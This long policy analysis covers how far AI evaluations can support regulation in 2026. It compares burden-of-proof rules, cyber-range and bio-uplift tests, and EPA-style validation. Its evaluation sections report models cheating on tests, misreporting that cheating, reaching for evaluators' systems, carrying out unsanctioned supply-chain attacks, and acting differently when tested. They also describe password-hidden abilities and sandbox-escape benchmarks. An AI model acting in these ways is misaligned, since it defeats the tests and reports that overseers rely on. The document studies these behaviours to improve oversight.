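The old policy also had a lower threshold, for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic found an easier way to handle similar uncertainty about that threshold. In a note of 10 February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling the threshold out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. When a duty requires as little as writing a report, a company can take it on without settling whether the model has crossed the threshold.

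### What critics and defenders make of it

Critics say Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back just as keeping it was about to become expensive, and that this makes it easier for competitors to do the same. Some also argue that if-then commitments cannot work because nobody has a test good enough to tell when the "if" condition has been met. They prefer measures that don't depend on one, such as liability for harm or a moratorium on new data centres.

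Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replies that the commitments were never unconditional. He had developed the idea in 2023 with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's original description allowed a company to continue if others were racing ahead, as long as it admitted that its own work was no longer safe. He also expects a pause by Anthropic alone to achieve little. Some competitors would see it as an opportunity, and the public would probably think the company was raising a false alarm because the evidence is so unclear.

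Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to slow down or stop if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the company's models lacked the relevant abilities, although he does not think it made any unreasonable calls. He has a financial interest in Anthropic, but this admission reflects poorly on the company, so it deserves some weight.

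A developer can lose sales by finding that its own model is dangerous. That is a good reason not to let developers judge their own evidence under a strict rule, but a much weaker reason to reject the rule itself, since an outside body would not lose sales by making the same finding. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties decide which safety arguments are adequate. A law could also bind competitors, which would remove one of Anthropic's main reasons for refusing to pause alone, though it would not make the evidence any clearer.

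### Bills in Congress

Several American proposals would give the government a role before AI models are released. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that developers using more than a set amount of computing power submit their models for government testing, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators later sought to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

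Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act leans furthest towards precaution. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Schiff (2026) argued in September that "we can't wait", in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. Targeted News Service carried his announcement of the bill on 3 December.

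To approve a model, a regulator has to judge whether the model is safe enough with its safeguards on, which is the hardest thing to measure in this debate. If the regulator cannot tell and withholds approval, the model stays unreleased. But approval can be easy or nearly impossible to get, depending on the standard of proof. A regulator that must approve a model unless it finds a specific danger will approve many models that it would reject if it could refuse whenever it was unsure.

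The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. Maloy said that companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But in the same press release, Jacobs described the power to stop models as an emergency measure for those that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That would put the burden of proof back on the government, since an unclear test result is hardly proof of immediate danger. The press release does not explain what happens when evaluators cannot tell whether a model is dangerous.

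Transformer describes three other parts of the draft, which differ in how much a regulator would have to measure:

- Government evaluators would work inside AI companies. They could see whether a company ran its tests properly and what it left out, but they would have no better tests than the company's own scientists.
- Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, such as breaking into another company's computers. A court would examine harm that had already happened, so nobody would need to predict it. But a company might be unable to pay for a catastrophe, and victims might struggle to prove which model caused it.
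- The government could limit how fast capabilities grow. It would need a measure of overall ability that stays meaningful as models improve, and Anthropic's repeated rewording of its research threshold suggests how hard that is. Computing power is easier to count, but developers keep getting more ability out of the same amount.

Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so even this proposal gives companies and the regulator time to prepare.

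Other proposals leave the burden of proof on the government. Under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated and Politico published in October 2026, the government could block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that this would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. The draft also fits poorly with Anthropic's recommendation that developers make a strong case for safety. Anthropic said it would rewrite part of the draft.

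A deadline can shift the burden as well. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) commented on a framework that would require CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline for lack of staff, the developer could go ahead just as if the evaluation had found nothing wrong.

| Rule | What someone has to show | If the evidence is unclear |
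|---|---|---|
| Readiness trigger | The regulator finds the test adequate | The duty does not start |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The government proves an imminent catastrophic risk | The developer can release the model |
| CAISI evaluation with a deadline | Nothing that could block release | The developer can release the model |
| Anthropic's policy from October 2024 to February 2026 | The developer shows that the model is far from a threshold | The developer must add stricter safeguards |
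| Approval before release | The developer satisfies the regulator | The model stays unreleased |

### A standard that nobody can meet

Opponents object that requiring proof of safety amounts to a ban. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, it will probably never be possible to rule out a dangerous capability completely, and even modest assurance takes a lot of testing. If 3,000 independent attempts to break a safeguard all fail, a regulator can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 would succeed. To show the same for one in a million, testers would need about 3 million failed attempts in a row. Even then, a real attacker might try something no tester had thought of.

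Supporters reply that the burden can depend on how much harm is at stake. For a safeguard against crude scam emails, a regulator might accept 30 failed attempts to bypass it, which suggest a success rate below one in 10. For a safeguard against biological weapons, it could ask for thousands of attempts and an outside review. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are similarly graded. A developer guarding against amateurs making known weapons should show that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more dangerous. For new kinds of weapon, the argument should also hold against well-funded teams of experts.

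Grading the burden by possible harm makes the rule more reasonable for most models but does not help with the most dangerous ones. Those models carry the heaviest burden, and direct experiments on the harms they could cause are often impossible. A regulator would also need some idea of a model's abilities to decide how heavy its burden should be.

The duty can also call for safeguards instead of a halt. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards even though it could not show that the model was below the threshold. This works as long as the safeguard exists and the company can afford it. Anthropic thought the security needed for the higher safety levels was out of reach, so at those levels the same rule would have meant stopping.

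### Smaller companies and other countries

Long tests favour large developers. If a trial costs $10 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1 percent of it on the trial, while one with $100 million spends 10 percent. A large company may therefore welcome a heavy burden of proof that keeps competitors out.

A law can exempt developers below a certain size or amount of computing power, as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would. Anthropic's policy also suggests sparing smaller developers unnecessary work and letting one analysis cover a broad category of models. But an exemption based on company size would be hard to defend if a small company built a model as dangerous as a large one's. Computing power is a better basis, but its link to a model's abilities weakens as training methods improve.

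Strict rules in one country could also move development to another. Anthropic made this argument about companies when it warned that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace". A government can reduce the problem by applying the rule to every model sold in its market, wherever the developer is based, since few large companies would want to give up American or European customers. But a sales rule does little about a model that a foreign developer uses internally or lets anyone download, and the worst harms would cross borders. How much a strict national rule improves safety therefore depends on how far behind foreign developers are and whether their governments adopt something similar.

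Someone also has to decide when the tests are good enough to relax a precautionary rule. Officials may be slow to do so, because people will blame them for a disaster but seldom for a useful model that never came out. While delay under a readiness trigger benefits developers, delay under a precautionary rule costs them money, which gives them a reason to pay for better tests and press for a decision.

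## What AI evaluations can establish at the end of 2026

How cautious a law should be while tests are weak depends on the danger, because tests are much weaker for some dangers than for others. Some results could justify a penalty, such as a fine or a blocked release. Others justify only a duty to run the test and publish the result, and a few are too uncertain even for that.

### Breaking into simulated networks

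Evaluators can test hacking far more directly than they can test help with biological weapons, because a model can attack a simulated computer network without harming anyone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, builds such networks, called cyber ranges. On 1 December 2026 it published results from its hardest range in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*.

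Zero Energy is a test range that imitates the network of an invented company doing sensitive research. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but not in this one. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built the range with a security firm and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Three OpenAI models then tried to break in without human help and with their cyber safeguards switched off.

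GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but typically needed 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below about 78 percent, it would have less than a 5 percent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so the result is reliable, at least in AISI's own laboratory.

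The test's validity is more limited. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network, which was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login credentials. The test is good evidence that the models can compromise a well-protected network from a foothold inside it, weaker evidence that they can get in from outside, and no evidence that they can avoid detection.

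A second evaluator, Irregular, found a sharp rise in ability. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra attacked real software and hardware and solved 39 percent of "Hard" challenges, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any "Elite" challenges.

These tests could support a penalty. A model can reach OpenAI's existing "Critical" threshold for cyber ability by carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI concluded that its results support OpenAI's decision to put both Astra models in that category. A law could forbid developers to release a model that breaks into a named range unless they add specified safeguards, and fine those who release one without them.

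A failed attempt is much less informative. AISI's earlier study, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compared seven models and found that each tenfold increase in the computing power used during the test improved performance by a similar amount, with no plateau observed. GPT-5.6 Sol might have broken into Zero Energy with more time or a bigger budget. A law that relied on such a test would have to specify the budget.

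### Software and research tasks

METR measures how well models handle long software tasks. It gives a model more than 100 coding problems that take people between a few minutes and a day. It then estimates the model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

The method ran into trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) found that the model sometimes cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it also tried two other ways of scoring the same data:

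| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

R&D World reported that METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. If a law required extra safeguards above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below that threshold under METR's usual rule and above it under either alternative. A legislature could make the result predictable by settling the scoring rule in advance, but that would not show whether a model that cheated on a long task could have done it honestly.

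The suite also has too few long tasks. In January 2026, METR enlarged it from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. Only five of the 228 take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, so estimates for the strongest models rest on very little data.

For now, time horizons suit a disclosure duty better than a penalty. A company could publish its estimate with the cheating rate and the scoring rule, so that readers could see how much the estimate depends on each. Research ability is even harder to test, because a research project may take months and have no answer key. Anthropic has had to reword its threshold for automated research twice this year.

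### Help with biological weapons

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is still the more realistic test of biological uplift, meaning the help a model gives a person, but it was too small to establish whether AI provides any. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks. About 15 would have had to finish, roughly three times the share who finished without AI, before a standard statistical test could rule out chance as the explanation for the difference.

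A model that doubled an amateur's chance of success would matter a great deal if the task were making a weapon. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from the rate in that trial, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part. Each participant would need weeks of laboratory time. Researchers can learn more from a smaller trial by scoring partial progress, as Hong and colleagues also did, but they must then assume that progress on the early steps predicts success on the whole task.

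Many models are also superseded before such a trial could finish. AISI published a test of GPT-6 Astra on 28 September 2026. An eight-week trial starting that day would still have been running on 17 November, when OpenAI published the safety documentation for the model's successor.

Written problems like those Zhang and colleagues set can produce clear results within days, but they leave out the laboratory work. Neither kind of test would let a regulator fairly fine a company for exceeding a particular level of uplift. But results from both are good enough to publish, and a regulator that wants a margin of safety could use them to justify precautions.

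### Resistance to misuse

Tests of safeguards are much better at revealing a weakness than at showing that none exists. If a red team finds a prompt that reliably produces dangerous instructions, another laboratory can check the result by trying the prompt on the same model. If the team finds nothing, someone more skilled might still succeed.

Automated attacks have made this gap more obvious. In February 2026, AISI published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests, against the best-defended systems. A model that had passed a careful manual test in January could therefore have been vulnerable a month later without changing.

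Safeguards can also fail when someone alters the model. In October 2026, AISI tested publicly downloadable protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The filtering was effective and selective, but further training might undo its effects. Testing only the original model would miss that risk, so evaluators have to retrain the model and test it again.

A law that fined companies for every successful jailbreak would probably penalise every company, including those with the best defences. A fairer law would penalise companies that fail to fix a reproducible jailbreak within a set time after learning of it. The regulator could prove a breach by running the same attack again after the deadline. The law could also require companies to disclose how long their red teams worked and what they found.

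### Cheating and other unsanctioned behaviour

The weakest tests concern a model's dispositions, meaning what it tends to do when it could do something else. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, examined how five models behaved when they could break the rules of a test. Each had to find a hidden sequence of letters and numbers by hacking into a simulated system, within stated limits. AISI used another AI model to check the record of each run for rule-breaking. AISI uses "cheating" without necessarily implying an intention to deceive.

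All five models tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder reports that the rate ranged from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4. With a sample of that size, chance could move the rate by about three percentage points in either direction. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 12.6 percent is therefore too close to GPT-5.4's to say which model cheats more. AISI treats all the rates as minimums because its monitor may have missed some attempts.

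When asked, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left it out too. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's own evaluation systems. That episode is good evidence that the behaviour can occur, but it provides little evidence of how often it would occur in ordinary use.

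Trends also depend on which behaviour evaluators measure. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and its rate of cheating. But in September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks spread through software that other people install. A regulator could not use either result as a general measure of honesty.

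Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so good behaviour during an evaluation may not carry over to real use. AISI reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

A fine based on the cheating rate would be a mistake at present, because the company with the best monitor would find the most cheating and pay the most. A duty to disclose incidents and how the company looked for them would be more sensible. Even then, the public should not use the published rates to rank companies unless the same evaluator ran the same tests on all their models.

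### What reviews of benchmarks have found

Most AI tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule and are far less elaborate than a cyber range. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the articles describing these benchmarks, 53.4 percent gave at least some evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers said it did. Among the benchmarks whose makers defined what they were measuring, 47.8 percent used a definition that experts dispute.

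Only 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Suppose one model answers 72 percent of 200 questions correctly and another answers 75 percent. Chance could easily produce that gap, but a reader who sees only the two scores might think the second model is better. A regulator with a pass mark of 74 percent would fail the first model and pass the second for no good reason.

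The choice of questions can mislead too. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that does not allow calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score does not predict how well it would handle larger ones.

The review shows that publication at a leading conference is not enough to make a benchmark suitable for use in law. It covers articles published up to 2024, and most of their benchmarks were not designed for regulators. It does not show that AISI's ranges have the same faults.

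In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They reasoned that two tests of the same property should rank models in a similar order, even if the scores differ. But the rankings from the safety benchmarks often agreed only weakly.

When Desai and colleagues scored BBQ, a widely used bias test, for accuracy, its ranking of models was closer to the rankings from the reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. Developers often report BBQ as their only bias test for commercial releases, so a company could make its model appear less biased just by improving its reasoning. Weak agreement between two benchmarks does not prove that either is invalid, because they may define safety in different but reasonable ways. But if a regulator let companies choose between them, a model's result could depend on which one the company chose.

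Agent tests, in which a model carries out a series of actions, add sources of error. *Measurement Without Validity* (August 2026) examined 55 papers on such tests and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. The correction matters because two graders who each pass 90 percent of answers at random will agree 82 percent of the time. Caban, its author, chose the papers to illustrate particular problems, so the share among all papers on agent tests could be quite different.

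The paper also cites a study of ten popular agent benchmarks that found flawed tasks in seven. In one of them, an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline booking tasks. Before adopting a test, a regulator can easily catch an error like this by running a useless agent through it.

### Where the 194,955 questions came from

Caban cites *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 194,955 benchmark questions and found none about abilities central to loss of control. These came from only six benchmarks, and one general-knowledge test, MMLU, supplied 59 percent of them, although Caban describes the questions as "the entire public benchmark corpus".

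Prandi and colleagues began with tests that five leading developers had reported using. They left out coding and mathematics tests because they considered them less relevant to safety. The six tests they analyzed also did not include SecureBio's biology tests, which OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported using. That omission helps explain why they found only 17 questions on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

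An AI model sorted the questions into categories. It agreed well with human experts on a sample of 597, but the categories were broad. A factual question went under hallucination if a wrong answer could count as making something up, which is why more than 88,000 of the questions in that category came from MMLU. The 61.6 percent figure for hallucination is also an average across the six benchmarks, so the smallest, with 790 questions, counts as much as MMLU, with 115,700.

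The finding still shows that the general tests in developers' reports reveal almost nothing about loss of control. But tests designed for those dangers already existed. AISI had published RepliBench, a benchmark for abilities that a model would need to copy itself, a few months before Prandi and colleagues' paper. In March 2026 it added SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether models can break out of the isolated environments that evaluators use to contain them. A regulator would have to assess those tests separately.

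### Tests that wear out

An AI test can become useless within months as models improve, whereas a laboratory method that detects lead at 5 micrograms per litre will still detect it in ten years, because lead does not change. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an earlier AISI range with weaker defences, succeeding in only 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, which it expected to stay difficult for some time, but the Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it.

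Private evaluators have had similar trouble. David Slater, a co-founder of the red-teaming company Armadin, told Axios that the company's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, 2026). Slater has a commercial interest in harder tests, but his account is consistent with AISI's experience.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that frontier models could complete with 80 percent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. If the faster rate continued, models would take about nine months to master a test whose hardest tasks were four times as long as those they can complete now. If a standards committee took three years to approve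 that test, the length of task models could complete would grow about 200-fold in the meantime.

El Filali and Bedar repeat the advice to write questions so hard that a model three times better than today's would still score zero. This delays the point when models master the test, but nobody can tell in advance by how long. A test that every current model fails also cannot show which of them is closest to being dangerous.

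A worn-out test is still useful for some purposes. If a law requires safeguards for any model that can break into a range like Zero Energy, the two Astra models have crossed that threshold, and a harder range will not change the result. But evaluators can no longer use the test to measure how far past the threshold a model is, because every stronger model also gets a perfect score.

An old test can also remain informative for weaker models. AISI found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a cyber range that the best closed models have just solved could help a regulator assess open models for several more months. Assessing open models is valuable because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

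### A separate answer for each danger

In December 2026, a single finding on whether AI evaluation is mature would be wrong for some safety duties. Some cyber tests are mature, but if a regulator declared evaluation mature for every duty, companies could face fines over biological uplift that a trial of 153 people could not measure, or over cheating rates that depend on the monitor used. Declaring the whole field immature would delay cyber duties, even though two models had broken into a hardened network in all 23 completed runs.

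The Commission's proposed trigger had this weakness because it called for a single finding on all the high-risk rules. With a separate finding for each danger, a duty to add cyber safeguards could begin now, while companies published their biological results and researchers ran larger trials. The findings would also have to distinguish between the uses of a test, because Zero Energy is ready to show that a model needs safeguards but not that it can do without them.

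## How a regulator could judge that a test is ready

A regulator that makes a separate finding for each danger needs criteria to decide whether each test is good enough. The Commission's proposed trigger included none because it didn't define "adequate". Regulators of water pollution and toxic chemicals have made such findings for decades, and AI regulators could borrow much of their procedure.

### How EPA approves a way to measure pollution

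American factories and sewage works need permits to discharge wastewater, and they generally have to measure pollutants with methods that EPA has approved and listed in Part 136 of its regulations. EPA's *Protocol for Review and Validation of Alternate Test Procedures* (2018) explains how a developer can get a modified method onto the list.

The number of laboratories depends on how widely people will use the method. One is enough if a laboratory wants the method only for itself. Nationwide use on one kind of wastewater takes three laboratories, and nationwide use on every kind takes nine. EPA's *Protocol for Review and Validation of New Methods* (2016) set the same numbers for methods that detect a pollutant in a new way. Each laboratory then goes through these steps:

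1. To find the detection limit, it analyses at least seven samples containing a small, known amount of the pollutant and seven blanks containing none. The limit is the smallest amount it can reliably tell apart from zero.
2. To measure accuracy and precision, it adds a known amount to four samples of clean water. If it adds 10 micrograms and measures 8, it has recovered 80 percent. Precision is how closely the four results agree.
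3. It analyses a check sample from an outside supplier.
4. It measures the pollutant already in real wastewater, adds a known amount to two portions and sees whether it finds the increase. This shows whether other substances in the water interfere.

The developer may train the laboratories beforehand but should not help them during the study, because the written instructions have to work without the developer present. EPA may also accept a slightly less precise method if it is cheap enough to allow more frequent monitoring.

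Before a method that passes the trial becomes official, EPA must propose adding it to the list, publish the data behind the proposal, take public comments and publish a final decision, according to J. J. Keller's copy of the regulation. Opponents can then challenge the decision in court.

### How long approval takes

EPA's Method 1621 gives a rough total for organic fluorine compounds, including PFAS, in water. EPA's *AOF Single-Laboratory Validation Study Report* (April 2022) covered tests in one laboratory. Nine laboratories then tried the method, and EPA (2024) reported that 96 percent of the samples with a known added amount gave results between 50 and 150 percent of that amount. A reading of 10 micrograms could therefore reflect a true amount of about 7 to 20 micrograms.

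EPA finished *Method 1621* in January 2024, but the document carries a notice that the method is not approved for checking compliance. EPA signed a proposal to approve it in December 2024. In February 2026, almost four years after the first study, EPA's *Methods Update Rules* page still listed the approval as a proposal.

Method 1628, for a group of banned industrial chemicals called PCBs, has been delayed even longer. EPA (2021) reported that it had met every goal of its multi-laboratory study by April 2021, but it was still in the same pending proposal in February 2026. Part of the delay comes from EPA's practice of bundling methods into one large rule. Separate rules would take too many staff, according to EPA's *How to Get Methods Approved*. An earlier bundle took two and a half years from proposal to final rule.

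Measurement can begin during the wait for an approved method. EPA's *Alternate Test Procedures* explains that a facility can ask permission to use a reviewed method at its own site. When no approved method exists for a pollutant, a permit applicant may generally use any suitable method and describe it, according to EPA's *Clean Water Act Methods Update Rule 22* (2025).

EPA is stricter when it wants comparable figures from across the country. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the agency declined to include microplastics in its next round of national drinking-water monitoring because no validated method was accurate and precise enough.

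### How toxicologists validate a test

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes guidelines for testing whether chemicals are harmful. Its *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance* (2005) requires a new test to be reliable and relevant. Relevance is close to validity and always refers to a defined purpose, so a test can be relevant for screening chemicals but not for setting a safe dose.

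Developers of a chemical test must publish a detailed protocol, show how much results vary within and between laboratories, and make all the data available for review. They must also try the test on reference chemicals whose effects are known, preferably labelled only with code numbers so that the laboratories don't know what result to expect.

Laboratories can struggle to get matching results even with good equipment. In *International harmonization of test method validation* (Harrill, 2025), EPA toxicologist Alison Harrill describes a failed attempt to validate a test using human cells that multiply when a chemical acts like oestrogen. The validation ran from about 2004 to 2011 and cost more than $4 million. The organisers gave up because a relatively minor difference in procedure prevented laboratories from reproducing each other's results.

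That study was unusually expensive; the average is $300,000 to $500,000. The OECD is now revising its guidance to include clearer checks on whether a test is ready for an expensive trial, according to ESTIV's *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods*. Writing an official guideline typically takes one to three years after the OECD accepts the project, according to ICAPO (2026), a coalition of animal-protection groups.

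### Six criteria for an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation should first give similar results in different laboratories. To check this, several laboratories would run the same written protocol on the same model, with the same time limit and computing budget, and without help from the evaluation's developer. The American, British and Singaporean national AI institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B together in a 2024 pilot, and a larger group of institutes tested AI agents in 2025. These exercises were mainly meant to work out how to test, so a regulator can learn little from them about how much a score would change from one laboratory to the next.

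The test should also detect abilities that the organisers know are present. Chemists check their methods this way by adding a measured amount of pollutant to water and seeing whether they detect it. Similarly, AI researchers can train a capable model to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password, then give the model to laboratories without the password. A laboratory that still draws out the ability has shown that its methods can find a hidden one. The check is imperfect, because an ability hidden by deliberate training may be easier or harder to uncover than one that developers have overlooked.

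These trials also produce error rates, which the evaluators should publish along with the number of models tested. A detection rate of 80 percent is much less reliable if it comes from 5 models than from 500.

The fourth criterion is whether scores predict what happens outside the laboratory. For hacking, researchers could check whether high-scoring models also do well in authorised attacks on real companies with security teams on duty. They can't run an equivalent check for biological weapons, so a regulator would have to accept weaker evidence or limit what the test is used for.

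To resist gaming, an evaluation needs tasks that developers have not seen. If a model solves 80 percent of the published tasks and 50 percent of equally hard secret ones, its developer has probably trained it on the published set. Laboratories should also check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

Finally, approval should have an expiry date. EPA's older PCB methods, which it validated in 1978, test for seven commercial mixtures. PCBs in the environment have since changed in composition, so these methods can miss them. In January 2025 EPA proposed withdrawing the methods because the results "can create false confidence that PCBs are not present". An AI evaluation could become misleading within a year.

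Replacing old tasks with new ones would extend an evaluation's life, but the new tasks may measure something different. EPA faces the same problem with what it calls method-defined parameters, which are quantities, such as "oil and grease", that are defined by the procedure used to measure them. It lets laboratories make many small changes to other chemical methods without asking, but it restricts changes to these because a new procedure may change what is measured. Most AI scores also depend on the procedure in this way, so evaluators who replace tasks should run the old and new versions on the same models and publish the difference.

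### A worked example with invented scores

Suppose four laboratories run a cyber evaluation of 100 hacking tasks on ten models. All the scores are invented. A score of 50 or more flags a model as dangerous and is shown in bold. The organisers already know which models are dangerous, because professional hackers have spent a month trying to break into a realistic but undefended network with each model's help.

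| Model | What the organisers know | Lab 1 | Lab 2 | Lab 3 | Lab 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Capable | **88** | **85** | **90** | **84** |
| B | Capable | **74** | **71** | **77** | **70** |
| C | Capable | **58** | **54** | **61** | 46 |
| D | Capable, hidden by a password | **55** | 31 | **62** | 28 |
| E | Capable, hidden by a password | 27 | 22 | **52** | 20 |
| F | Not capable | 41 | 38 | 44 | 35 |
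| G | Not capable | 33 | 30 | 36 | 29 |
| H | Not capable | 22 | 20 | 25 | 18 |
| I | Not capable | 12 | 10 | 14 | 9 |
| J | Not capable, trained on published tasks | **63** | **59** | **66** | **57** |

The four laboratories reach the same verdict on seven of the ten models. Lab 3 always gives the highest score and Lab 4 the lowest. This suggests a difference in procedure, such as a longer time limit, that a stricter protocol could remove. But all four flag model J, which is harmless, so agreement between laboratories does not show that their verdicts are correct.

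The evaluation flags the five capable models in 14 of 20 results, a detection rate of 70 percent. It flags the models that hide nothing in 11 of 12 results, but D and E, which hide their abilities, in only 3 of 8. It also wrongly flags the harmless models in 4 of 20 results, all from J. So the evaluation works well on ordinary models, but it often misses hidden abilities and fails the gaming criterion. Nobody has checked whether it predicts attacks on defended networks. The tasks will also soon be too easy, since model A already solves most of them.

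The evaluation is ready to support a duty to report. All four laboratories ranked the seven ordinary models in the same order, so the scores are informative even though they vary by several points. Companies would need to disclose which laboratory ran the test, under what limits, and whether they had trained the model on the published tasks.

One laboratory's results would not be enough to trigger a duty to add safeguards, because Lab 4 missed three of the five capable models. If a flag from any of the four laboratories triggered the duty, it would apply to all five and wrongly apply only to J, whose developer could ask for a retest on secret tasks. A regulator could reasonably call the evaluation ready for this use, but should not treat a low score as proof that a model needs no safeguards, since only one laboratory caught E.

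Withholding release takes stronger evidence than ten models can provide. A test that misses 45 percent of capable models would still catch five out of five about one time in 20, and one false alarm among five harmless models is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 66 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that the test misses fewer than 10 percent of capable models, the organisers would need to try it on 29 of them with no misses. They could train variants of the models they have, but a test tends to fail on variants in the same way, so each variant adds less evidence than a new model would. A regulator might still hold back a flagged model as a precaution, but it could not claim that the evaluation was conclusive.

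### How much testing a regulator can demand

Using more laboratories and more models makes a finding more reliable but costs more. The EU's principle of proportionality requires any measure a regulator imposes to be suitable, necessary and balanced. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply this principle to the tests that Article 55 requires in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Several of them work at the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, though they write in a personal capacity.

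An evaluation is suitable if it gives a minimum amount of useful information about the risk. It should be realistic, sensitive to changes in ability, specific to the danger and scientifically rigorous. It is necessary if every less burdensome evaluation would be less informative. It is balanced if the burden does not clearly outweigh the benefit, given the company's size and how dangerous the model is.

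EU law already has something like a readiness requirement in its suitability condition. The condition applies each time a regulator demands a particular test, so a bad test can be rejected without suspending the whole duty to evaluate. A company told to run a benchmark that every current model passes would have a good argument that the demand was unsuitable.

Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones only if the results are unclear or worrying. Their examples are three cyber evaluations. HonestCyberEval shows a model code containing a planted flaw, so a model that fails even with this help is probably weak, but success is little evidence that it is strong. BountyBench is closer to the work of security experts but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the most vulnerabilities and appears to cost the most.

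Testing in stages could save a lot of money. Suppose a quick test costs $10,000, a full one costs $1 million, and 5 of 20 models do well enough on the quick test to need the full one. Testing in stages would cost $5.2 million, compared with $20 million for giving all 20 the full test. But this approach works only if a model that fails the quick test lacks the ability. Models D and E in the invented example might fail it and never get the full test. Regulators should try the quick test on models with hidden abilities before relying on it to clear any model.

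### Who should decide

A regulator can weigh a test's errors against the harm at stake, and it is accountable for the result. But it can also be slow, as EPA has been with Method 1628, or give in to a government that wants to start or delay a duty.

Standards bodies have technical expertise and can spread the work among many organisations. American law generally requires EPA to adopt their methods unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical, but the bodies must still submit their validation data. They can finish late, as CEN and CENELEC did, and companies that would have to pass a test often help to write it.

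A scientific panel is best placed to estimate error rates, but it has no special authority on how many false alarms society should tolerate, and scientists may keep asking for more studies. Independent members may also be hard to find because the field is small. For example, one member of Mougan's group declares a financial stake in the evaluator Irregular.

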